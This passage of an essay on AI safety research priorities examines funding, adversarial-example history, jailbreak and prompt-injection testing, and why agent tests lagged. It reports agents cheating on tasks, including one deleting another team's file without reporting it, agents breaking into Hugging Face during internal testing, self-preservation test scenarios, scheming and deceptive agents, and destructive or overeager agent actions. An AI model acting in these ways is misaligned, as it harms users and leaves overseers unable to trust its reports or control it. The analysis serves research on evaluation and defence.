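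Habryka's concern came up again after the grants became public. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a forum post from July 2024, objected to $1,045,620 for a Princeton project on software engineering and $547,452 for one at Carnegie Mellon on office work. Both lead researchers were also developing agents, and one had co-founded a company that builds them. A member of the funder's staff had said in a webinar that applicants would need to put some effort into building a capable agent, since a weak one would understate what models can do, but that most of the work should go into measurement. One person replied to the post that without these grants, developers would probably find another benchmark to aim at, but the public might not get an equally good source of information. That person was still mildly sceptical of the grants, because many such projects turn out underwhelming.

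Zhang and colleagues faced the same question when deciding whether to publish Cybench. They acknowledged that releasing it could lead to stronger hacking agents sooner, but published it anyway, arguing that similar tools were already available, that defenders could use it too, and that governments lacked evidence.

The rise in Cybench scores from 17.5% to 100% doesn't settle the dispute, because agents would have become much better at hacking without the benchmark. AI companies had strong commercial reasons to improve their agents, and skill at programming carries over to hacking. Cybench probably had little effect on the speed of progress, but no comparison exists that would measure it. The benefit is easier to see, since two governments used the benchmark within months, although that doesn't show they took more precautions as a result. The funder evidently still took the risk seriously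 in 2025, when it asked in its call for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

The dispute also complicates the anchoring explanation. A funder that kept paying for chatbot tests in 2023 would have made the same grants whether it was acting out of habit or had anticipated agents and decided that better tests of them would do harm.

### Other funders and the missing data

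Coefficient's choices matter so much because of its size. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest, gives rough totals for AI safety grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it emphasizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly grants that its own staff seek out |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advice to large donors |
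| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Limits on AI development, and positive uses |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |

Coefficient gave about 70% of the money the bulletin counts for 2025. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to a little over half in 2026, even though its spending will more than double. The figures are best guesses and include some double counting. But a field with several large funders should depend less on what one group of reviewers happens to know.

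Several funders can cover each other's gaps only if they choose differently. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and funding had grown to £27 million by the time it announced the first 60 grants. The project's partners include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and two public research bodies, Canada's CIFAR and UK Research and Innovation. Pooling money saves applicants from writing the same proposal several times, but it also means that all the partners miss any danger the shared programme leaves out.

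Small specialist funders can fill some of the gaps. For instance, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $150,974 to a 2024–2025 project on how AI systems can adapt quickly and safely to new teams. Several benchmarks that Li and colleagues later surveyed also deal with danger from other agents.

Coefficient also seems to spend only a small part of its money through lists of technical topics. Its planned $40 million call was a tenth of what it gave in 2025. In September of that year it awarded one research organization, FAR.AI, $28.7 million over three years, more than it had spent in total under the 2023 call. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a larger technical team, a fellowship and a governance team among the things the grant pays for. An organization with that support can move to a new threat without waiting for a new call, or keep working on an old threat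 for three years.

Some of the funder's calls in 2026 weren't organized around technical threats. Its governance call closed in January, according to Granted AI, and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes a March call that was partly about helping new people enter the field. Applicants to such programmes have less need to fit their ideas into a technical category. But the grantmakers' judgement then counts for more, so any bias towards familiar subjects could remain, and it would be harder to see without a published list of categories.

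There is very little data on grants by topic, which would help to test all this. The bulletin has no such breakdown, and public grant records usually give a recipient, an amount and a sentence or two about the purpose. An informal count in late 2024 put evaluations and benchmarks at about two-thirds of the technical safety money that Open Philanthropy had given that year. The count relied mostly on grant names and missed grants not yet published. It fits the idea that one funding call can change what a field works on, but it doesn't separate tests of agents from tests of chatbots.

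Even complete grant records would omit the projects that funding categories are thought to suppress. A better test would compare all the proposals a funder received, including rejected ones, before and after it changed its list of categories. If proposals about payments, for example, appeared only after the funder added payments to the list, the categories were steering the research, but if researchers had been proposing them for years, the problem was in how the funder reviewed proposals.

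## Publication habits, skills and careers

Researchers compete for publications as well as grants, because papers at well-known conferences help them get jobs. If reviewers find some kinds of paper easier to judge, researchers have a reason to keep writing them, even when a funder would pay for something new. Research on fooling image classifiers is an extreme example.

### Ten years of tiny changes to images

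About a decade ago, researchers found they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. In an example from security researcher Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a model went from 88% confident that a photo showed a tabby cat to 99% confident that it showed guacamole after a tiny change.

Researchers turned this discovery into a game with fixed rules. A computer stores the red, green and blue at each point of an image as numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. In the example that Rando, Zhang and colleagues give in *Position* (2026), the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label, δ the change, and L the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. The attacker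 looks for the δ that gives

max L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every number *i* in the image

A stored value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The classifier's score is the share of test images it still labels correctly after the attack.

These rules made papers easy to write and compare. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the loss, and an attacker can use almost the same procedure to adjust the image and increase the loss. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Someone with a new defence could run a standard attack on a standard set of images, without a simulated company or human judges, and report one number that a reviewer could check against last year's. Carlini puts the total at more than 9,000 papers in ten years.

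Few real attackers have to keep their changes invisible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and could attack only with an invisible change, but they found no convincing case. People who illegally stream a boxing match have to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but they can crop the picture because their viewers will put up with it. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car. An attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

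The 8/255 limit on changes to pixel values isn't a good measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually changes many of those values by far more than the limit.

Defences built for this game often failed outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background of each image, the digits were still easy to read, but the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, with a median of six attempts before the first error. Many other defences made the classifier less accurate on unaltered images, so an attacker who submitted such images until one was mislabelled would have succeeded more easily than with no defence.

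Security researchers had been studying more realistic attackers for years, such as spammers who misspell words to get past a filter. According to Gilmer and colleagues, most of the image work developed without close links to that research. Image researchers chose a threat that was easy to measure and stayed with it. This wasn't strictly anchoring, because they hadn't been left behind by a change in the threat. The same habit could keep safety teams working on chatbot tests even if every team member agreed that agents were more dangerous.

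The field also did not solve the problem it had set itself. Carlini says the best scores on a popular set of small images rose steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off. Published defences kept breaking. Carlini recounts defeating one from a leading security conference by changing a single character in the attack code. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly, but only 5% under the corrected attack.

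Failures like these made reviewers suspicious, mainly of defences. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) say in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that a new defence had to be almost perfect to get published, while reviewers accepted attacks that relied on implausible assumptions. In one attack from a 2023 conference paper, a hospital employee hides improper access to patients' records from detection software. Even the more modest version of the attack required the employee to know of about 24,700 of the hospital's record requests in a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

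The same preference shows up in the software. IBM's open-source toolbox for testing the security of models listed 31 defences against such attacks, all of which modified the model or filtered its inputs. Eykholt and colleagues, some of whom work at IBM, point out that attackers usually have to send a model many odd-looking queries first, which a company could watch for. A researcher who picked a defence from the toolbox wouldn't have come across that idea.

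### What the toy problem was good for

Ian Goodfellow, who helped establish the standard measure, intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solutions might carry over to harder problems. He also co-wrote the 2018 critique, which concludes that the solutions had not carried over. But in a footnote, he defends the study of small changes as basic research that may later help security.

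There is a good argument for starting with a toy problem. A classifier that can't withstand an attacker who can make only small changes to an image can't withstand one who can change it freely, so Rando and colleagues describe robustness within that limit as necessary but not sufficient for security. The shared limit also let researchers compare methods on equal terms, which is hard when each paper uses a different threat model.

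The rules also let researchers catch mistakes. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Without an agreed definition of success, the inventors of those defences could have argued that the critics were testing something else. Carlini claims he can tell within two days whether a new defence for image classifiers works, and doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model.

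The most useful lesson, which still applies to agents, was to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

### Did jailbreak research repeat the pattern?

In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine learning conference, Javier Rando, who had published attacks on language models, compared jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed to recognize images most accurately. In his account, a typical paper took a model that people already knew how to jailbreak, varied the method (with a new fictional scenario, for instance) and reported a success rate 5% higher. Such a paper can be correct without revealing a new weakness.

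Rando pointed out that researchers still tested defences with GCG, an early automated jailbreak, and made little use of its slightly better successors. If the papers that introduced those successors had taught the field much about security, researchers would presumably have adopted their methods. The essay asked researchers to break systems that others claimed were robust, or to explore new threat models, including those for agents.

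Rando also published some replies. One was that routine papers train newcomers and build a community that may later make a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but wanted those people to work on more promising problems where they could. Another reply was that models were getting harder to attack. Rando accepted this too, but attributed most of the improvement to companies surrounding their models with safeguards that outsiders can't examine.

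Publication counts only loosely support the claim that AI safety teams are anchored to old threat models. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, searched for research on jailbreaks of chatbots and agents and found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences. They note that the closest earlier reviews of jailbreaks and guardrails mainly looked at single exchanges with a standalone model. That suggests a habit carried over from chatbots, although the reviewers may have been summarizing the studies that existed.

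Much of the growth in research on automated red teaming may reflect growth in AI publishing overall. Publications on the topic roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, while ten leading conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022.

Image research had an artificial problem but clear rules. In a position paper that first appeared in February 2025, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that research on language models has lost those clear rules, which makes its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper's published title ends "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", where ML is machine learning and LLMs are large language models.

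Jailbreaks are harder to score than attacks on image classifiers, which succeed if the label is wrong. Someone has to decide whether the model's reply is harmful, and even people can struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. A model asked to repeat a harmful sentence would technically give a harmful reply, but nobody would learn anything from it. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because the attacker may type anything. And since a model reads text as separate units, an attacker can't adjust a request by tiny amounts as they can an image. People still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do.

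Results are also hard to check. Companies update their models without saying so, so a second team may be attacking a different system from the first. A defence that filters replies with a model much like the one judging the test can get an almost perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses.

Researchers may stay with old threats partly because realistic ones are hard to measure, and not only out of habit. Success can be easier to judge for a prompt injection than for a jailbreak, since the agent either sent the email or it didn't. But a rigorous test of prompt injection needs a realistic environment with working tools, and adding tasks to one takes a lot of work. Rando and colleagues also think a standard toy version is inherently difficult to make, because an attacker can hide instructions in almost anything the agent reads. A researcher could believe that prompt injection matters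 more than jailbreaks and still write the jailbreak paper because it will be finished by the deadline.

Some of the complexity may be a good sign. Rando and colleagues themselves set out an opposing view, that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real ones. If so, papers would be less tidy because they used a better threat model.

The critics disagree about how to fix this. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked for realistic attackers, preferably based on attacks that had happened. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes splitting the problem into smaller parts that researchers can evaluate with less ambiguity. Taken too far, that would bring back toy problems. Rando and colleagues suggest that a paper should state whether its aim is to demonstrate a real danger or to understand how attacks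 work, so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. This seems sensible to me. Researchers should be able to publish a convincing attack on a working agent without a neat score, or a small, exact experiment without claiming that it protects anyone.

### What safety researchers publish

Paper counts show which topics get attention but are less useful for separating work on chatbots from work on agents. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses language models to sort 69,290 papers from the ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 2,182 were about safety. The two papers use different categories, so the table matches them only roughly.

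| Topic | Three companies | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with feedback, and overseeing them | 39% | 23% |
| Working out what happens inside a model | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and red teaming | 13% | 25% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% | 0.9% |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | 0% | 0.1% |

The last two rows are the closest to a category for agents, and both are nearly empty. Some tests of agents may have been counted in other rows, since neither study has a category for a single agent that uses tools. A paper on prompt injection, for example, could fall under red teaming. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops and the separate conference tracks for benchmarks, where many agent tests probably appeared.

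The difference is clearer in the fourth row, where companies devoted a much larger share of their safety papers to dangerous capabilities than the conferences did. Company researchers have direct access to the newest models, and their employers' safety frameworks call for dangerous-capability tests. Academics have neither, and a test of this year's model may be out of date before a conference publishes it.

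Delaney and colleagues explain the companies' choices mainly by what a topic does for the business. Training with human feedback began as safety research, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. The researchers saw little commercial reason for companies to study interactions between AI systems, and expected the subject to progress slowly without outside money or effort. If they are right, a company could neglect an agent risk without having any attachment to chatbot tests. (Companies don't publish everything, so the true shares may differ.)

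Conference research has changed direction quickly before. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% belonged to groups concerned with attacking, constraining or testing them, up from 18%. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chat models. The 2025 figure is more reliable because it comes from 1,282 papers, while the 2020 shares come from only 34. Publication habits didn't stop the field from taking up chatbots within a few years, so it is harder to argue that they would keep it focused on chatbots for long.

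Researchers may find it harder to move to studying agents, though. Of these papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, which suit chatbot tests, and fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. A researcher who finds a new failure by watching AI agents deployed in a company would have to persuade reviewers to accept an unusual kind of evidence.

Silva and Oduro focused mainly on another omission, race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned it in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Their definition of safety assigns most work on social bias to ethics, but they also found that papers on racial harm hardly ever described it in terms of safety. So the field leaves out long-standing harms as well as new ones, and a fixation on chatbots can't explain that.

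*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, and found that the companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. In its wider collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, only about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

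Strauss and colleagues describe something close to anchoring in testing. They say benchmarks draw on known failures and older models, and someone has to label every item in advance, so they cover only what researchers already know how to measure. But they blame the wider gap on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with AI that might cause human extinction. If they are right, researchers missed everyday harms partly because they focused too much on future risks.

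The study can't show how much attention agents received. None of its search terms for high-risk uses concerns agents that act through tools, and it left out system cards, where companies report many of their agent tests. Paper counts are therefore better evidence of what earns academic credit than of what safety teams work on.

### Skills and hiring

People who join a safety team from different fields are likely to look for danger in different places. A former content moderator knows how to check text against a policy. A machine learning researcher tends to examine the model and try to improve a score, while a security engineer is used to asking what an attacker could reach through the rest of the system. Each could develop the sort of information filter that misled Kasper's engineers.

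The image research offers some evidence of such a filter. Eykholt and colleagues conclude from the literature that many researchers who attack models know little about how cyberattacks unfold. A criminal usually has to study the target and gain access before exploiting anything, and defenders can interrupt either step. Papers that begin with an attacker who already has the model leave out both steps. The same omission would be a serious problem in research on agents, because an agent's permissions and connections determine how much harm an attack can do.

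The kind of experience a team has probably matters more than how long it has had it. Security is a much older field than chatbot testing, but its habits suit work on agents quite well. A team that hired security engineers in 2022 to test a chatbot may have been better prepared for agents than a new team of only language model researchers.

Training programmes could pass old habits on to newcomers. Suppose a trainee has a three-month placement, or roughly 500 working hours, and needs to produce a paper in that time to get a job. Ding and colleagues' desktop tasks took more than twice as much work, so the trainee couldn't build a similar agent benchmark alone, but could easily improve a jailbreak on an existing benchmark. After a few such projects, the trainee would be good at jailbreaks and have a CV that makes the next jailbreak project easier to get, so they might fall into a competency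 trap.

This obstacle should shrink once somebody else has built the agent tests. Most students could afford the fees for Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, for example. If time and cost were the main problem, trainees should have started moving to agent research soon after the first good benchmarks came out in 2024. A trainee who still chose to study jailbreaks in 2026 would need another reason, such as a supervisor who knew the subject or a grant that specified it.

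The careers of some leading researchers count against the idea that skill with chatbot tests keeps people from moving on to newer threats. JailbreakBench, a standard 2024 benchmark for chatbot jailbreaks that Rando and colleagues cite, lists Edoardo Debenedetti, Maksym Andriushchenko and Florian Tramèr among its authors. Later that year, Debenedetti and Tramèr helped write *AgentDojo*, and Andriushchenko was the first author of *AgentHarm*, two of the earliest agent benchmarks. Before their work on language models, Tramèr and Carlini had studied attacks against image classifiers.

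These are prominent people with unusual freedom to choose their projects, and a junior employee may have much less. A researcher with a strong reputation can risk a paper that reviewers find odd, while someone who needs one more publication before applying for jobs has more to gain from beating an existing benchmark score. The leaders of a field can therefore move to new threat models early while most of its papers still address older ones.

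Researchers can also carry habits and criticisms between universities and companies. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between the universities and companies they studied, but say that researchers constantly move between the two. Rando and Carlini, for example, both list Anthropic as their affiliation on the 2026 version of their paper. A company that hires researchers like them gets people who know the old tests well and have already published criticisms of them.

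There is much less evidence on hiring and training than on papers. None of the three paper counts covers job advertisements, training courses or red teamers' previous work, and author lists don't show who wanted to study agents and gave up. Interviewers could ask testers about particular projects they dropped, and why, because people may not recognize their own habits when asked about them in general. A company could also compare its testers' backgrounds with when they first proposed an agent test. If former moderators proposed such tests later than former security engineers on the same team, their skills would probably be part of the reason. If both groups proposed them early and managers turned them down, better training wouldn't have made much difference.

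## Other explanations for the delay

A manager may turn down a proposed agent test for reasons other than attachment to chatbot tests. The test may cost too much, the model may be due for release within days, or the agents may not yet work well enough to be worth testing. Any of these would delay agent testing even without anchoring. Each cause, including anchoring, would delay different tests and have a different remedy.

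### Cost, time and access

An agent uses the model at each of the many steps in a task, so testing it costs more than testing a chatbot. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices from a public leaderboard of programming agents. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, costs several hundred dollars. A pass through a longer benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. Those prices cover one agent in one configuration, so comparing three models under four system prompts requires paying for 12 passes. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of about $800, and all 242 runs in the collection cost about $46,000.

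Simulated environments also add time to testing. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that they take up about 34% of the testing time on one benchmark of web tasks and 41% on another where a second model plays the user. On a maths test, nearly all the time goes to the model's own reasoning.

These sums matter to a student but not much to a company that sells the model. Tests of advanced hacking can cost far more. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, which is more than all 242 of those agent runs cost together.

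Outside testers are also short of time. In July 2026, some told Axios that their time with a new model before its release had shrunk from weeks to days. They often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

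A short testing window gives teams a reason to reuse old tests, regardless of habit. Suppose a team has a model for five working days and a new agent test takes eight days to build. Even a team that had never tested a chatbot couldn't finish it in time. The team could build the test beforehand on an older model, but only if someone pays for its time between releases.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks these limits all exist because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

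Poor access to models can't explain the delay at the companies themselves, though, because their teams can use their own models whenever they like. If access had been the main obstacle, companies should have published agent tests before outsiders did. With prompt injection, outsiders published first. *AgentDojo* came out in 2024, before any company's system card reported results. The price of running tests is also a weak explanation for large companies, and some agent tests, such as Cartagena and Teixeira's, are cheap to run. The labour of building a test is a better explanation, but once one team publishes a test, others don't have to build it.

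### Models that outrun their tests

David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and help from human experts. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "useless". If progress is that fast, a safety team could drop all its old habits and still be behind, because its new test would be out of date soon after the team finished it.

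If this explanation is right, agent tests should age at least as fast as chatbot tests. Cybench and InjecAgent did age quickly. But that doesn't explain why companies published no prompt injection scores for nearly two years after OpenAI's red teamers had demonstrated the problem. When public tests such as InjecAgent appeared in 2024, GPT-4 still failed many of the cases, so the tests weren't yet too easy for the models.

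Some of the progress was also foreseeable. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a forecast from early 2025 that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026, which was about right. A safety team could have used such a forecast to decide how hard the following year's tests should be.

A forecast of how models would improve would have been less help in deciding which dangers to test for. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how suddenly a dangerous ability can appear. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5% at exploiting a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it scored 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The forecast would have missed this jump because the model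 hadn't changed.

### Tests had to wait for working agents

If an agent can't work out how to send an email, it is hard to test whether it would misuse an email account. A harmless result could mean that the agent is safe or that it is incompetent. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person less than 10 minutes. A year later the figure was about half an hour. In late 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that agents still relied on specialized tools and supporting software, so a poor score might have reflected that software as much as the model.

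If teams delayed mainly because agents did not work yet, all of them should have started testing soon after agents began to work, whatever tests they had inherited. The growth in public benchmarks fits this explanation, since Li and colleagues found the sharpest rise in 2025, the year OpenAI launched Operator. Prompt injection fits it less well, because OpenAI's red teamers could already demonstrate the attack on plugins in March 2023, so at least a simple test was possible.

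Some agent risks will remain hard to test even as agents improve. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can assess misuse, at least in principle, if they are better than likely attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model. To assess what an agent might do on its own initiative, testers would need to know how it tends to behave in situations they haven't thought of. They can set up a tempting scenario and catch an agent behaving badly, but good behaviour doesn't prove much, because the agent may have recognized the test.

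A sensible team might therefore keep testing for misuse, where results are easier to interpret. Counting the team's tests would not distinguish this choice from anchoring. But the difficulty of interpreting results mostly concerns hidden motives. A program can check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, whatever the agent's motives.

Timing is a poor explanation for one other delay. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned against relying on tests just before release. Such tests are standard for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm inside the company developing it. Eighteen months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of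 the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Outside testers often still got only the finished model long after METR published its objection. Anchoring could explain this, with companies keeping a routine from consumer products after it stopped being useful. But companies also had commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from unfinished models.

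### What companies get punished for

Developers have the strongest reasons to look for problems that users will notice. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) says that they study training mainly to fix faults in a model's abilities and usability, and perhaps to catch visible misbehaviour. If a model has hidden goals that never affect the product, a rushed team has no product reason to search for them. Tests of the finished model also delay its release by as long as they take. (Apollo intends to carry out the assessments it recommends, so it has an interest in the argument.)

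The law can favour jailbreak testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many less capable models could find the same flaws.

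A company that has had to withhold its newest product for almost three weeks because of one jailbreak will test for jailbreaks, no matter how worried its staff are about agents. Anthropic had already doubled the number of people working on safeguards against jailbreaks in the month before the launch.

If incentives decide what companies test, new tests should appear when a harm starts to cost them money or lead the authorities to intervene. OpenAI's first published prompt injection scores fit this explanation because they came with Operator, a product that depends on reading strangers' web pages. But OpenAI also launched plugins as a product, and it published no such scores with them. Perhaps too few customers relied on plugins for the risk to matter commercially, but there is no public evidence either way.

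### Why jailbreak testing is still worth doing

Teams may also keep testing for jailbreaks because jailbreaks are still dangerous. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week in early 2026. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A novice could get that help through conversation, without using an agent.

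Testing also leads to improvements. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant. Davies attributed the gains to engineering work, which developers can direct better if someone shows them where their safeguards fail.

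Some developers have done much less of that work. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. The cost was $58 for the weakest of four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Defences already exist against every type of attack that worked. Jailbreaking is an old threat, but a team that stopped testing for it would miss a large and fixable difference between models.

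Jailbreak tests can also change with the threat. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak made a model find the flaw before anyone else could, it would get a high rating. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Most older benchmarks don't adjust for this and would count the jailbreak as a success in both cases.

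Resistance to hostile text should also protect agents, since an instruction hidden in an email reaches the model as text, much like a user's message. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only minor changes to adapt a chatbot jailbreak for agents, so a defence against one version could well help against the other. The protection is incomplete, however, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted harmful users far better than they resisted injected instructions.

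### Chat safeguards and agent cheating side by side

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that reports both kinds of danger. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes these results for three models released in November:

| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken | Biological weapons safeguards broken | Agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
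| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The figures for weapons are the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds, whether the attempt is a single message or a longer conversation. The figure for cheating is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

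These percentages aren't comparable, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 51% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may close the account long before the fiftieth. An agent, however, can cheat without an attacker. A business that ran 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's with GPT-6.2 Astra could expect about eight cases of cheating, most of which would probably do far less harm than a successful request about nerve gas.

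Cheating rates also vary far more across agents than across these three models. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a company choosing an agent would learn a lot from this test.

Gray Swan lists 54 models in each weapons test but only 20 in the test of cheating. Anchoring could explain the gap, but so could the higher cost of agent runs or a lack of older models that work well as agents. Experience with jailbreaks doesn't seem to have held Gray Swan back. It has run public red-teaming competitions since 2024 and also uses them to collect prompt injections.

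### Threats from an imagined superintelligence

Some critics within AI safety think researchers are too attached to future threats rather than old ones. In their view, researchers start by imagining a superintelligence that hides its goals, conspires with other AI systems and resists being shut down, and then look for the same behaviour in current models. A tester might tell a model that it is about to be replaced and could save itself by breaking a rule. If the model does so, the tester reports an urge for self-preservation.

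The critics think a simpler explanation is more likely: a model that reasons well will work through whatever story it is given, and when its instructions conflict, it has to break one of them. They think current models are dangerous because they are unreliable, not because they scheme, and that staged scenarios about scheming draw attention away from ordinary failures.

Users' complaints give this view some support. The website behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. About 43% concern overeagerness, such as doing more than the user asked, and 17% concern destructive actions. Hidden backdoors account for 0.4%. The harm was negligible or minor in 79% of cases and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and many come from sites popular with programmers,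 so they are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs.

They also can't rule out scheming, because a model that hid its aims well would leave its user with nothing to report. For this reason, Apollo Research wants to look for warning signs during training. Some behaviour that critics considered far-fetched, such as agents working together and deceiving people, happened outside staged scenarios in the 2026 incidents.

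This critique fits the order of the tests better than anchoring does. ARC tested for replication before it was a danger, while prompt injection scores were published well after prompt injection had become one. It is less clear that one kind of test delayed the other. ARC was an outside group, so its work can't have taken many testers from OpenAI's own red team.

### Which predictions the evidence can check

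The table gives a prediction for each explanation that anchoring doesn't share.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Teams adopt an agent test as soon as it is cheap | Testers took up Cybench within months; adoption dates for most other tests are unknown |
| Access | Companies test agents before outsiders do | Outsiders published several of the first agent tests |
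| Speed | Agent tests go out of date as fast as chatbot tests | Cybench and InjecAgent did |
| Timing | All teams start soon after agents begin to work | Public benchmarks grew fastest in 2025, but prompt injection scores came late |
| Incentives | Tests follow product launches, losses and new laws | Prompt injection scores came with Operator but not with plugins |
| Imagined superintelligence | Tests for future dangers come before tests for everyday harm | Replication tests came well before prompt injection scores |

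If anchoring causes the delay, testers should be slow to adopt a new test even when it is cheap and available, so the prediction about cost offers the most direct comparison between the explanations. Testers adopted Cybench quickly, which is evidence against anchoring. But Cybench works much like an exam, so they could adopt it without changing how they thought about danger. A cheap test that required them to watch how an agent behaves would be more informative.

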